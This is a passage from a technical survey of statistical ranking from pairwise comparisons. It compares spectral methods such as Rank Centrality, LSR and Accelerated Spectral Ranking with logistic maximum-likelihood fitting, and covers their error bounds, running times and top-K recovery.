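Σ_j w_j × k_ij/(w_i + w_j) = w_i × Σ_j k_ji/(w_i + w_j).

This is the balance equation of a chain that moves from j to i at the rate k_ij/(w_i + w_j). The left side is the flow into item i, and the right side is the flow out. The likelihood solution is therefore also a stationary distribution, but of a chain whose rates depend on the unknown strengths.

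Luce Spectral Ranking (LSR) avoids this circularity by treating all strengths as equal when it sets the rates. The denominators are then the same for every pair and cancel out, so the rate from j to i is k_ij, the number of times i beat j. If every compared pair met equally often, this gives the same answer as Rank Centrality. Otherwise the two differ, because Rank Centrality uses the share of wins and LSR uses the number. A pair that met once has as much influence as a pair that met a hundred times in Rank Centrality, but much less in LSR. Both methods recover the true strengths as data accumulate on every compared pair. For LSR, k_ij approaches m_ij w_i/(w_i + w_j), so w_j k_ij is symmetric in i and j and detailed balance holds again.

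The iterated version (I-LSR) puts the estimated strengths back into the denominators and solves for the stationary distribution again. In the example, the first estimate of 0.487, 0.327 and 0.186 gives the sums 0.814 for A and B, 0.673 for A and C, and 0.513 for B and C. Dividing each win count by the sum for its pair yields these rates:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3/0.814 = 3.68 | 4/0.673 = 5.95 |
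| B | 7/0.814 = 8.60 | – | 2/0.513 = 3.90 |
| C | 6/0.673 = 8.92 | 8/0.513 = 15.59 | – |

Wins between the two weaker responses now count for about 1.6 times as much as wins between A and B. The new stationary distribution is 0.475, 0.354 and 0.171, which removes most of the difference from the likelihood solution. A second reweighting gives 0.471, 0.355 and 0.174, which matches the likelihood solution to three decimals.

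Maystre and Grossglauser proved that I-LSR converges to the maximum-likelihood solution from any positive starting point, provided that Ford's condition holds. Newman's 2022 iteration solves the same balance equation for one item at a time, holding the other strengths fixed, whereas I-LSR fixes the rates and solves for all items together. Rank Centrality with equal numbers of comparisons can be seen as the first round of I-LSR, which ends in the logistic fit. Later work on uneven graphs examined when a single reweighting is enough, and Fang and colleagues include a two-step spectral estimator among the methods that can match the precision of maximum likelihood in large samples.

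### How far apart the estimates are

The derivation also covers rankings and choices among more than two items. The method treats a ranking as a series of choices, with the best item chosen from the full list, then the best of the rest, and so on. Maystre and Grossglauser simulated 64 rankings of 1,024 items and broke them into groups ranging from pairs to the full list. Maximum likelihood was more accurate than LSR at every group size, which is why they call LSR an approximate method. An earlier spectral method, which splits each ranking into pairs and treats the pairs as independent, fell further behind as the groups grew.

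Negahban and colleagues had found no visible difference between spectral and likelihood estimates. The amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement with the later test. Each item in their simulation took part in about 1,900 comparisons, against 64 in the pairwise version of the later test. The error measures also differ. The later test used the average error of the scores, which gives weak items the same weight as strong ones.

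On real data, Maystre and Grossglauser measured the root-mean-square distance between the spectral scores and the likelihood scores. For 1.13 million votes on which of two YouTube videos was funnier, it was 0.417 with LSR and 0.432 with Rank Centrality. For GIFGIF, a set of 95,281 votes on which of two animated images better expressed an emotion, it was 1.286 with LSR and 1.295 with Rank Centrality. Using counts instead of shares made little difference on either dataset. A shift of 1.29 in a score difference would turn an even match into one that the first item wins 78% of the time, so the choice between spectral and likelihood methods can matter a lot on sparse data. We can't tell from these distances which estimate was closer to the truth, although the likelihood did better in the simulations.

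### Running times

Negahban and colleagues reported that Rank Centrality ran about ten times faster than logistic fitting. They compared an optimised eigenvector routine with a standard regression function in R and a basic gradient method whose step size they had not tuned, so the result is weak evidence of how the best available algorithms would compare.

The 2015 comparison is more informative because it includes Zermelo's iteration and Newton's method. The times below are in seconds, with the number of rounds in brackets. LSR computes a single spectral estimate, while the other three methods iterate until they are within 0.01 of the likelihood solution.

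| Data | Items | Comparisons | LSR | I-LSR | Zermelo | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 16,187 | 1,128,704 | 34 | 414 (12) | 22,444 (8,680) | failed |
| GIFGIF | 5,503 | 95,281 | 1.9 | 22 (10) | 110 (119) | 72 (5) |
| Chess | 6,174 | 63,421 | 2.9 | 44 (15) | 56 (181) | 49 (3) |

In the chess data, 45% of games are draws, so the researchers used an extension of the model that allows ties. On the YouTube votes, I-LSR took about seven minutes and Zermelo's iteration took over six hours. I-LSR was faster only because it needed fewer rounds, as each of its rounds took about 13 times as long as one of Zermelo's. On the chess data, the three likelihood algorithms finished within 12 seconds of one another.

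Poor connectivity seems to slow Zermelo's iteration. It updates each item's strength using only the item's direct opponents, so information takes many rounds to cross the graph. Each round of I-LSR instead solves a problem on the whole graph. The spectral gap of a simple random walk was only 0.002 on the YouTube data, against 0.408 on GIFGIF. Maystre and Grossglauser also made a graph sparser by splitting each ranking of ten kinds of sushi into five separate pairs. Zermelo's iteration became markedly slower, but I-LSR did not. However, Zermelo's iteration needed only 181 rounds on the chess data, where the gap was 0.007, so the gap alone doesn't predict the running time. These tests predate Newman's iteration, which does not need to solve for a stationary distribution in each round.

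### Accelerated Spectral Ranking

Finding the stationary distribution can be slow. In *Accelerated Spectral Ranking*, Agarwal, Patil and Agarwal (2018) traced the slowness to self-loops, the steps in which the walk stays at the same item. Rank Centrality divides the probability of every move between items by d_max, the largest number of opponents any item has. If one item has many opponents, the walk therefore rarely leaves items that have few.

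The extreme case is a star, in which one central item is compared with every other item and no other pairs are compared. With 101 items of equal strength, d_max is 100. The walk moves from an outer item to the centre with probability (1/100) × (1/2) = 0.005 and otherwise stays put, so an average visit to an outer item lasts 200 steps. The chain's spectral gap is also 0.005, so the power method takes about 2,760 rounds to shrink the error a millionfold.

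Accelerated Spectral Ranking (ASR) divides by each item's own number of opponents d_i:

P_ij = (1/d_i) × k_ji/m_ij.

An outer item now sends the walk to the centre half the time. The gap rises to 0.5 for a star of any size, and the same reduction in error takes about 20 rounds. The change of divisor breaks the old balance condition, but with exact probabilities a new one holds, because

w_i d_i P_ij = w_i w_j/(w_i + w_j)

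is symmetric in i and j. The stationary distribution is then proportional to w_i d_i, and dividing each entry by d_i recovers the strengths. For pairwise data, this is the chain that Dwork and colleagues had called MC3, with the missing correction added. Without it, the walk overrates items that have many opponents.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that ASR and Rank Centrality return identical estimates on any data set for which both chains have a unique stationary distribution, so ASR is faster but no more accurate. They also proved that, with exact probabilities, the gap of the Rank Centrality chain is at least d_min/d_max times the gap of the ASR chain and at most equal to it. In the three-response example, every item has two opponents, so the two chains are the same and ASR is no faster.

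The algorithm can also run without a central computer. In each round, every pair sends both of its items the sum of their current strengths. Each item multiplies each sum by its share of wins in that pair, then averages the results over its opponents to get its new strength. If the shares are exact and the strengths correct, each product for item i, with strength w_i, is (w_i + w_j) × w_i/(w_i + w_j) = w_i, so the strengths stay the same. Each round corresponds to one step of the ASR chain, so machines that each hold part of the data can run the chain by sharing strengths without sharing the comparisons.

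### A guarantee without the degree ratio

Although the estimates are identical, the faster chain led to a new error bound that applies to Rank Centrality as well. For pairwise data it has the form

½ Σ |ŵ_i − w_i| ≤ C × log(d_avg/(d_min w_min)) × d_avg/(μ d_min) × √(log n/L),

where the strengths sum to one, ŵ_i is the estimate, w_min is the smallest true strength, μ is the gap of the ASR chain and d_avg is the average number of opponents, weighted by strength. The gap μ is at least ξ/(2κ²). If κ is bounded and the number of compared pairs is about n times a power of log n, the total number of comparisons needed is about n/ξ², again up to powers of log n.

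For the star with equal strengths, d_avg is about 2 for any number of items n, so slightly more than n comparisons are enough. The 2012 bound depends on the ratio d_max/d_min, which is n − 1 here, and requires a number of comparisons that grows as a much higher power of n. Large ratios also occur in practice, and Agarwal and colleagues found a ratio of 600 in the YouTube data and 106 in the GIFGIF votes on anger.

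Another weakness of the new bound is that it shrinks with the number of comparisons per pair but not with the number of opponents per item, whereas the 2012 bound depends on the product L d_max. If each pair is compared only once, the new bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative, however many opponents each item has. Preference data often have this form. For example, the GIFGIF votes on anger contain 66,505 comparisons spread over 64,830 pairs. Later analyses of uneven graphs address this case more directly.

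Agarwal and colleagues tested the speed of ASR on 500 simulated items, with 100 repetitions per setting. On a random graph it needed somewhat fewer rounds than Rank Centrality, and on a star it was faster by orders of magnitude. As they added items to the star, the number of rounds stayed about the same for ASR but kept growing for Rank Centrality. On the YouTube and GIFGIF votes, with invented wins added to keep the walk connected, ASR also reached its highest likelihood in fewer rounds. A round takes about as long in both methods, so ASR's running time was shorter too. The tests compared only spectral methods and did not include any algorithm for logistic fitting.

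## How the choice of compared pairs limits accuracy, 2014 to 2020

The guarantees for Rank Centrality get much worse on poorly connected graphs. The cause could be the method, a loose proof or the data, and only a limit that applies to every method can tell us which. Between 2014 and 2020, three groups of researchers derived such limits and showed how they depend on the comparison graph.

### The error no estimator can beat

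An estimator's worst-case error is its largest expected error over all possible true scores. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve, so analysing any one estimator gives an upper bound on it. A lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every possible estimator, including those not yet invented.

The worst-case error depends on how far apart the true scores can be. If all scores must be equal, the statistician can report that without looking at the data and make no error, as Negahban and colleagues point out. If scores can be arbitrarily far apart, the worst-case error is infinite, because an item that wins every comparison could be ahead by any amount. The bounds therefore assume that every score lies between −B and B for some fixed B.

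Proofs of lower bounds use lists of scores that are hard to tell apart. Suppose two lists of nearly equal scores differ by a pattern v. The comparisons provide evidence for telling them apart in proportion to vᵀΛv. If this is small, any estimator will give similar answers under both lists, so its error under at least one of them will typically be about half the difference. When v is an eigenvector of Λ with eigenvalue λ, vᵀΛv is λ times the sum of the squared entries of v, so that sum can reach about 1/λ before an estimator can tell the lists apart.

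### Bounds from the Laplacian's eigenvalues

Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, proved two lower bounds for rankings of any length, including pairs. The BTL model is equivalent to giving each item a random value centred near its score in every comparison, with the higher value winning. The first bound shows that even an estimator given these values by an oracle has a total squared error of at least about ½ Σ 1/d_i, where d_i is the number of comparisons involving item i and the sum leaves out the item with the fewest. The number of comparisons N must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of items n. But this bound depends only on how often each item appears, so it is nearly the same for a chain of items as for a well-connected graph in which items appear about as often.

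Their second bound does account for connections. If 0 = λ_1 ≤ λ_2 ≤ … ≤ λ_n are the eigenvalues of Λ, then for some scores the expected total squared error is at least

4 × (1/λ_2 + … + 1/λ_n).

On a disconnected graph, λ_2 is zero and the bound is infinite. This is a Cramér–Rao bound, which applies only to unbiased estimators, whose average over repeated data sets equals the true value. Hajek and colleagues suspected that a bound of the same form holds for all estimators but could not prove it.

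Their upper bound for logistic fitting, with scores restricted to a known range, includes a factor of log n. Shah and colleagues then removed that factor in a 2016 journal paper. The expected total squared error of logistic fitting is at most a constant times n/λ_2, while every estimator has an error of at least a constant times n²/N for some scores. The constants depend on B.

The upper bound follows from a simpler result. If v is the list of errors from logistic fitting, the expected value of vᵀΛv is at most a constant times n on any connected graph. Since vᵀΛv is at least λ_2 times the total squared error, dividing by λ_2 gives the bound. Dividing vᵀΛv by N instead gives the mean squared error of the score differences between compared pairs, which is about n/N whatever the graph. Accurate predictions for compared pairs therefore do not show that the whole scale is accurate.

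We can identify good designs from the same quantities. Each comparison adds 1 to each of two diagonal entries of Λ, so the eigenvalues sum to 2N and λ_2 can't exceed 2N/(n − 1). If λ_2 is within a constant factor of this maximum, the upper bound matches the lower bound of n²/N. This is true when people compare every pair equally often, for a star, and for expanders, which are sparse graphs in which every group of items has many links to the rest. An expander is often more practical than comparing every pair. With 1,000 items, comparing every pair once takes 499,500 comparisons, while a graph with ten opponents per item needs 5,000.

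A chain, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, is worse. Shah and colleagues place its total squared error between n³/N and n⁴/N, up to constants. The bounds differ because the upper one, based on n/λ_2, is calculated as if every pattern of error were as poorly constrained as the worst one. In a chain, the worst pattern is an error that changes gradually from one end to the other, and the data constrain most other patterns much better. Shah and colleagues conjectured that the true limit is proportional to the sum of 1/λ_i, as in the Cramér–Rao bound. They proved this for a related model in which each comparison returns a noisy numerical difference instead of a winner.

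### Why the variance is four times the resistance

Effective resistance turns that sum into a statement about each pair. Suppose first that the graph has only two items, compared m times. The fitted score difference is the logarithm of the observed odds. Its variance for large m, as Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2020), in *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model*, calculate, is approximately

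(w_i/w_j + w_j/w_i + 2)/m.

If two items have equal strengths, the variance of their estimated difference after m comparisons is 4/m, four times the resistance of m parallel wires that each have resistance 1. In a chain from A to B to C, the variances of the two steps add, like resistances in series. If two separate routes connect the same items, the best weighted average of their estimates has a precision (one divided by the variance) equal to the sum of their precisions, like conductances in parallel.

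The general case follows from the likelihood equations. Let e be the list of errors in the fitted scores, and let g_i be item i's observed wins minus the wins it would expect under the true scores. When scores are nearly equal, p(1 − p) is about 1/4 for every comparison. The derivation then has three steps:

1. Changing the scores by e changes the expected wins by about Λe/4. The fitted scores make expected wins equal observed wins, so Λe/4 ≈ g and e ≈ 4Λ†g. Here Λ†, the pseudo-inverse, reverses the effect of Λ on lists that sum to zero.
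2. Each comparison adds 1/4 to the variance of both items' wins and −1/4 to their covariance, because one item's win is the other's loss. The covariance matrix of g is therefore Λ/4.
3. The covariance matrix of e is 4Λ† × (Λ/4) × 4Λ† = 4Λ†.

The variance of the fitted difference between items i and j is then

4 × (Λ†_ii + Λ†_jj − 2Λ†_ij) = 4R_ij,

where R_ij is their effective resistance. The last step is circuit theory. If one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j, the voltages v satisfy Λv = g′, where g′ is 1 at i, −1 at j and 0 elsewhere. The voltage difference between i and j is the quantity in brackets, and with a current of one unit it equals the resistance.

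This approximation is accurate when there are enough comparisons. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) proved in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that a fitted difference is approximately normal on sufficiently well-connected graphs. Its variance is the effective resistance when each comparison has conductance p(1 − p), which gives 4R_ij when every match is even. By Rayleigh's principle, adding comparisons never raises any resistance.

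The average resistance over all pairs is 2/(n − 1) times the sum of 1/λ_i, so the Cramér–Rao bound and the average resistance measure the same property of the graph.

### Matching bounds through resistance

In 2019, Hendrickx and colleagues proved a lower bound of this form without assuming an unbiased estimator. They considered graphs with k comparisons on every edge and fitted the scores to the observed log-odds by least squares. The squared relative error in the strengths is at most about κ²Ω_max/k, where κ is again the largest ratio of two strengths and Ω is the electrical resistance between two items when each edge is an identical wire. No method can do better than about Ω_avg/k in the worst case. In 2020 they gave each edge a weight based on its estimated variance. They reported upper and lower bounds that agree up to a constant when k is large, and for equal strengths these reduce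 to the sum of 1/λ_i.

The table shows the bounds of Shah and colleagues, without their constants, next to the leading term of the total squared error that the variance rule predicts when all scores are equal.

| Graph | Eigenvalue bounds | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | n²/N | 2n²/N |
| Star | n²/N | 4n²/N |
| Square grid | n²/N to n³/N | of order n² log n/N |
| Chain | n³/N to n⁴/N | 0.67 n³/N |
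| Two clusters joined by one edge | n³/N to n⁴/N | 0.25 n³/N |

Shah and colleagues could not determine whether a square grid was optimal. Its average resistance grows only as log n, so with many comparisons per edge it is within a logarithmic factor of the best design.

The theorems require many comparisons per edge. The 2019 upper bound holds only if k, the number of comparisons per edge, exceeds a multiple of the number of edges that lie on some direct route between two items. When people compare every pair among 100 items, there are 4,950 such edges, so the theorem would require thousands of comparisons per pair. In simulations by Hendrickx and colleagues on random graphs of 100 items, the error fell as 1/√k even when k was small, which suggests that the requirement is an artifact of the proof.

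### Three ways to spend 9,900 comparisons

Suppose there are 100 items of equal strength and a budget of 9,900 comparisons. People could compare each of the 4,950 possible pairs twice, or compare only the 99 pairs in a star or a chain 100 times each.

When every pair is compared twice, the resistance between any two items is 0.01 and the standard deviation of their score difference is 2√0.01 = 0.20. In the star, two outer items are connected through the centre, so the resistance between them is 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.28. The two ends of the chain are 99 edges apart, so the resistance between them is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 1.99.

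| Design | Spectral gap | SD, compared pair | SD, worst pair | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair twice | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Star, 100 per edge | 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Chain, 100 per edge | 0.099 | 0.20 | 1.99 | 0.82 |

The standard deviation for a compared pair is 0.20 in all three designs, as expected from the result for tested differences. The chain is inaccurate because 99 small errors accumulate between its ends. An error of 2 would make an even match look as if the first item wins 88% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation between the ends to 0.20 would take 99 times as many comparisons, or about 980,000.

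### Graphs without cycles

The star and the chain have no cycles, so only one path connects any two items. On such graphs, Rank Centrality and logistic fitting give exactly the same strengths, as long as each item in a compared pair has beaten the other at least once.

For logistic fitting, a connected graph without cycles has n − 1 edges, the same as the number of free scores. We can therefore set the score difference on each edge independently, by fixing one item's score and working outwards. The contribution of the edge between i and j to the log-likelihood is

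k_ij log σ(s_i − s_j) + k_ji log σ(s_j − s_i),

which is largest when σ(s_i − s_j) equals the observed share k_ij/m_ij. Since every edge can reach its own maximum at once, the fitted strengths satisfy w_i/w_j = k_ij/k_ji on every edge.

For Rank Centrality, removing the edge between i and j splits the graph into two parts. In the stationary distribution, the walk must cross from the first part to the second as often as it returns, and this edge is the only crossing. If π_i is the long-run share of time at item i, then

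π_i × k_ji/(d_max m_ij) = π_j × k_ij/(d_max m_ij),

so π_i/π_j = k_ij/k_ji. Both methods reproduce the observed odds on every edge. Because the graph is connected, these odds determine all the strengths up to a common factor, and the estimates coincide.

In the three-response example, dropping the comparisons between A and C leaves odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and 8 to 2 for B over C. Both methods then return strengths of 0.651 for A, 0.279 for B and 0.070 for C. They disagreed on the full data because the direct comparisons between A and C conflict with what the comparisons with B imply. The two methods' estimates can differ only where the comparisons form cycles with conflicting evidence.

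This equality also helps explain the weak guarantees for Rank Centrality. On a chain, the error bound of Negahban and colleagues grows as n², while the 2019 bound for least squares on log-odds grows as √n. A chain has no cycles, so least squares also reproduces the odds on every edge, and the two bounds describe the same estimate. The factor of n^1.5 between them, which is 1,000 for 100 items, comes entirely from how the bounds were proved.

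If the graph of compared pairs has no cycles, the model fits any set of results perfectly, so the data can't reveal misspecification. No error bound captures this drawback. For example, if preferences among three responses are cyclic, comparing only two of the three pairs will never show it. Comparing every pair among 100 items creates 4,851 independent cycles, each of which is a check on the model.

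### Unknown constants and average error

Bounds that ignore constants can rank families of graphs, but they do not predict the error in a particular study. Hajek and colleagues give explicit constants for logistic fitting. With 100 items, scores between −1 and 1, and every pair compared twice, their upper bound on the average error is about 30, even though the error cannot exceed 2 when both the true and the fitted scores lie in that range. The variance rule gives 0.14 for equal scores.

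Much of this excess comes from the dynamic range. When the limits on the scores widen from 0 to ±2, the bound grows by a factor of about 770. In simulations with 1,024 items, Hajek and colleagues found that splitting full rankings into separate pairs raised the squared error about fourfold when the scores were equal and about sixfold when they were between −2 and 2, so the range had a far smaller effect than the bound implies.

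Constant factors also matter when choosing between designs that are optimal in theory. When scores are equal, a star design needs twice as many comparisons as an even design to reach the same average error, and it depends heavily on the central item. If the central item's score were 5 higher than every other item's, an outer item would lose all 100 of its comparisons about half the time, in which case logistic fitting would have no finite solution. This is a practical concern for preference data in which every response is compared with the same reference response.

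The average error can also be low when one item is badly measured. Suppose 99 of 100 items each appear in nearly 200 comparisons, but the last appears in only 16. The standard deviation of its score is about 0.5, yet the average error rises only from 0.14 to 0.15. Bounds on per-item error for general graphs came later and required different proofs.

Finally, the bounds depend on the BTL model itself. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) studies weaker assumptions, including one under which the better item wins with the same probability however much better it is. Under that assumption, a connected graph is not always enough to rank the items. In a star graph, results against the centre would show only whether each outer item is better or worse than the centre, so even unlimited data could not order two items that are both better or both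 worse. Under the BTL model they can be ordered, because each item's win rate against the centre depends on how much better or worse it is.

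## The two methods on evenly sampled comparisons, 2017 to 2025

On an evenly sampled graph, each pair among n items is selected for comparison with the same probability p, and each selected pair is compared L times. Each item therefore takes part in about npL comparisons, and no bottleneck separates one part of the graph from the rest. Fang and colleagues note that much of the modern theory of the BTL model relies on this assumption, although real comparison networks often have clusters and very uneven numbers of opponents per item. Even in this favourable case, researchers changed their assessment of the two methods twice. They first found them equally good, then found logistic fitting more accurate, and finally found that a reweighted spectral method could match it.

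### Finding the top K items

Often only the best items matter, and a method with low average error can still miss them. In a 2017 paper, Yuxin Chen and colleagues therefore studied top-K recovery, which means identifying the K items with the highest strengths. They bounded the per-item error both for Rank Centrality and for logistic fitting with a ridge penalty.

How hard this is depends mainly on the gap between the last item that belongs in the set and the first that doesn't. Numbering the items from strongest to weakest, they define the separation as

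Δ_K = (w_K − w_{K+1}) / w_max.

If the strongest item has strength 1 and the two items at the boundary have strengths 0.8 and 0.7, the separation is 0.1. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The largest ratio of two strengths, κ, stays below a fixed constant as n grows.
- The probability p is at least a constant times log n/n.
- The total number of comparisons, about n²pL/2, is at least a constant times n log n/Δ_K².
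- For logistic fitting only, L grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Both methods then return exactly the right set with probability at least 1 − O(n⁻⁵). If the loss averages the L results of each pair, the penalty λ has to be proportional to √(np log n/L).

No method can reduce the number of comparisons needed by more than a constant factor. If p is below log n/n by a fixed proportion, some item probably has no comparisons. In 2015, Yuxin Chen and Changho Suh proved that every method has a substantial chance of failing for some item strengths when there are fewer than a constant times n log n/Δ_K² comparisons. Halving the separation therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

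The result follows from a bound on the largest error in the estimated strengths. For Rank Centrality, this error, divided by the largest true strength, is at most a constant times √(log n/(npL)). When this relative error is below Δ_K/2, it is too small to move any item into or out of the top K. The bound for logistic fitting has the same form.

Chen and colleagues also removed a factor of √(log n) from the 2012 bound on Rank Centrality's relative error, so that it matches the lower limit for all methods. The bound on the largest error is then only √(log n) times the bound on the average error, a factor of 2.3 for 200 items and 3.7 for a million. A 2016 analysis had proved the spectral method optimal only when each item had at least about √(n log n) opponents. For 10,000 items that is about 300 opponents, whereas the new theorem requires a constant times log n, where log n is about 9.

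### Leaving one item out

Bounding the error of a single item is difficult because all the estimates depend on one another. Let π be the stationary distribution of the observed chain P, and let π* and P* be the same quantities under the true probabilities. Since another step leaves each distribution unchanged, the error for item m is

π_m − π*_m = Σ_j π*_j (P_jm − P*_jm) + P_mm (π_m − π*_m) + Σ_{j≠m} (π_j − π*_j) P_jm.

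The first term is the noise in m's own results. The second is a fraction of the error on the left side, so it can be moved there. The third is a weighted sum of the other items' errors. These errors should largely cancel, but the weights P_jm and the errors π_j − π*_j both depend on m's results, so the usual theorems about sums of independent terms do not apply.

To break this dependence, Chen and colleagues imagine a second chain in which every transition to or from m has its expected value, averaged over both the results and the choice of opponents. The stationary distribution of this chain, π^(m), contains no information about m's comparisons. It is also close to π, because m takes part in only a small share of all comparisons. The third term then splits in two:

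Σ_{j≠m} (π_j − π_j^(m)) P_jm + Σ_{j≠m} (π_j^(m) − π*_j) P_jm.

The first sum is small because the two chains are nearly the same. In the second sum, the errors are independent of m's comparisons, so standard theorems show that they mostly cancel. The same argument applies to each item, with a different imaginary chain each time.

Logistic fitting has no transition matrix to modify, so the proof of that half of the theorem uses a gradient descent that leaves out one item at every step. The descent starts from the true scores, so nobody could run it in practice. The penalty ensures that it converges. The paper left open whether logistic fitting needs a penalty at all.

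### Simulations that ended in a tie

The accompanying simulations used 200 items and averaged 100 runs per setting. In the first set, Chen and colleagues drew strengths uniformly between 0.5 and 1. The two methods had very similar largest errors, which fell as p or L increased and barely changed when p and L varied but the total number of comparisons stayed fixed. The largest relative error was not much greater than the average one, as the theory predicts.

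In the second set, ten items had strength 1 and the other 190 had strength 1 − Δ. With p = 0.25 and L = 20, each item took part in about 1,000 comparisons. Both methods found the top ten more reliably as Δ grew. The penalty used there shrinks score differences by roughly a third when strengths are nearly equal. This hardly affects the ranking, but it would matter to anyone using the scores themselves.

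When κ can grow, the number of comparisons that the theorems require grows as κ² for the spectral method and as κ⁴ for logistic fitting. Both are upper bounds, so the difference may come from the proofs and doesn't show that the spectral method handles unequal strengths better. Later work found that logistic fitting is more accurate when strengths are unequal.

### From orders to constants

Two methods can need the same order of comparisons while one needs three times as many as the other. Pinhan Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, worked out the constants. They measure the gap at the boundary in scores, Δ = s_K − s_{K+1}, and assume a bounded dynamic range D. Logistic fitting recovers the top K exactly, with probability approaching one, when

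npLΔ² > 2V(D) × (√(log K) + √(log(n − K)))²

by any fixed proportion. The condition for Rank Centrality is the same except that a larger number, V̄(D), replaces V(D).

In the condition above, V(D)/(npL) is the variance of the estimated score of an item near the boundary, in the least favourable arrangement of the other items. Among M roughly normal errors, the largest is about √(2 log M) standard deviations. Exact recovery fails if the lowest estimated score among the top K items falls below the highest among the other n − K, so the gap must exceed the sum of the largest errors in the two groups. Squaring this requirement gives the condition.

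Pinhan Chen and colleagues also proved that these thresholds are sharp. Every method fails with probability at least 95% for some scores when it is below the threshold for logistic fitting, again by a fixed proportion, provided that L grows at least as fast as (log n)⁸. Rank Centrality fails in the same sense below its own, higher threshold when K grows with n, so its disadvantage does not come from a loose proof.

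The two constants are equal only when D = 0. When the top quarter of the items is the target, their formulas give:

| Dynamic range | Logistic fitting, V | Rank Centrality, V̄ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 13.2 | 37.4 | 2.8 |

At a range of 4, logistic fitting needs the largest gap when the lower three quarters of the items are far below the boundary, because most comparisons are then one-sided and carry little information. Rank Centrality needs the largest gap when the top quarter is far above the boundary item. With 200 items, K = 50 and 1,000 comparisons per item, these worst-case gaps are 0.69 for logistic fitting and 1.15 for Rank Centrality.

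Exact recovery is a strict standard, since a list of 50 that contains 49 of the right items counts as a failure. Partial recovery instead measures the share of the true top K that the method misses. When K is a fixed share of n, this error for logistic fitting is at most about

exp(−npLΔ²/(8V)).

The 8 comes from the fact that an item is misplaced when its score crosses the midpoint of the gap. The chance that a normal error exceeds Δ/2 falls as exp(−(Δ/2)²/(2 × variance)), and the variance is V/(npL). Rank Centrality has the same formula with V̄ in place of V. Because this constant is in the exponent, a moderate difference in it can have a large effect. If the formula gives logistic fitting a miss rate of 0.7% of the top items, a constant 2.8 times as large gives 17%.

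The requirement also depends on how many top items are sought. Finding most of the top quarter requires only that npLΔ²/V grow without limit, however slowly, but finding most of the top five requires it to exceed 2 log n, because any of thousands of other items could be wrongly ranked among the five.

The 2020 analysis by Pinhan Chen and colleagues also settled the question about penalties by showing that the unpenalised estimate achieves optimal average and per-item errors. They first showed that a lightly penalised estimate stays within 4 of every true score, and that the unpenalised estimate is close enough to it to stay within 5. These bounds keep the curvature of the likelihood large enough to give the optimal errors.

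### Why the earlier tests showed no difference

Pinhan Chen and colleagues ran their own simulations with 200 items, K = 50, p = 0.25 and L = 20. In one design, four groups of items had scores of 10, 6, 6 − Δ and 0. In another, they drew most scores at random between 0 and 10. Logistic fitting made fewer errors than Rank Centrality in every design of this kind, often by a wide margin. These were severe tests because a dynamic range of 10 means the strongest item is about 22,000 times as strong as the weakest.

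They then repeated the earlier two-level design, with one score for the top 50 items and a lower one for the rest, and the two methods again performed almost identically. This design could not have shown a difference between the methods. Its dynamic range equals the gap between the groups. If that gap is small, all the strengths are nearly equal and so are the constants, and if it is large, both methods find the right set without error.

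### The variance of each estimate

Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, explain where the difference arises by approximating the error of each score. Let y_ij be the share of comparisons that i won against j, and let p_ij be the true probability. For logistic fitting, with sums over i's opponents,

error in s_i ≈ Σ_j (y_ij − p_ij) / Σ_j p_ij(1 − p_ij).

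The numerator is the number of wins beyond expectation, divided by L. The denominator converts this surplus into a change of score. The formula treats the opponents' scores as known, which is accurate here because each item has many opponents whose own errors average out. For Rank Centrality,

error in s_i ≈ Σ_j (w_i + w_j)(y_ij − p_ij) / (w_i Σ_j p_ji).

The chain weights each surprising result by the sum of the two strengths, so a result against a strong opponent moves the estimate more than one against a weak opponent.

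Each share y_ij has variance p_ij(1 − p_ij)/L, and p_ij(1 − p_ij) = w_i w_j/(w_i + w_j)². The variances of the two estimates are therefore

logistic fitting: 1 / [L Σ_j w_i w_j/(w_i + w_j)²],

Rank Centrality: Σ_j w_i w_j / (L [Σ_j w_i w_j/(w_i + w_j)]²).

With equal strengths, both are 4/L divided by the number of opponents.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that (Σ a_j b_j)² ≤ (Σ a_j²)(Σ b_j²) for any two lists of numbers. Take a_j = √(w_i w_j) and b_j = √(w_i w_j)/(w_i + w_j). Then

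[Σ_j w_i w_j/(w_i + w_j)]² ≤ [Σ_j w_i w_j] × [Σ_j w_i w_j/(w_i + w_j)²].

Dividing both sides by the square on the left and by the last sum shows that Rank Centrality's variance is at least as large as that of logistic fitting. The two variances are equal only if a_j/b_j = w_i + w_j is the same for every opponent j, which means that all of i's opponents are equally strong. On an evenly sampled graph, this can hold for every item only if all strengths are equal.

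Gao and colleagues proved that, even with a single comparison per pair, the errors are approximately normal with these variances if the dynamic range is bounded and the average number of opponents grows faster than (log n)^1.5. They also proved that no estimator can improve on the average error of logistic fitting, even by a constant factor, across a small neighbourhood of any given scores. This is stronger than an ordinary minimax bound, which concerns only the hardest scores and so allows for a better method on easier ones.

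The simulations used one comparison per pair and scores drawn uniformly from an interval of length 2. From 500 items upwards, the distribution of a single score closely matched the normal prediction for both methods. For 1,000 to 5,000 items, the average errors also matched the predictions, and logistic fitting had the smaller error. However, the comparison graphs were dense. With 500 items, each item had about 240 opponents, and in the test of average errors with 1,000 items, each had about 870. The tests therefore provide little evidence about accuracy when an item has only ten or twenty opponents.

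### Equal and much stronger opponents

Suppose an item of strength 1 meets m opponents L times each. Half of the opponents have strength 1 and half have strength 9, so the item wins half of its comparisons with the first group and a tenth of those with the second.

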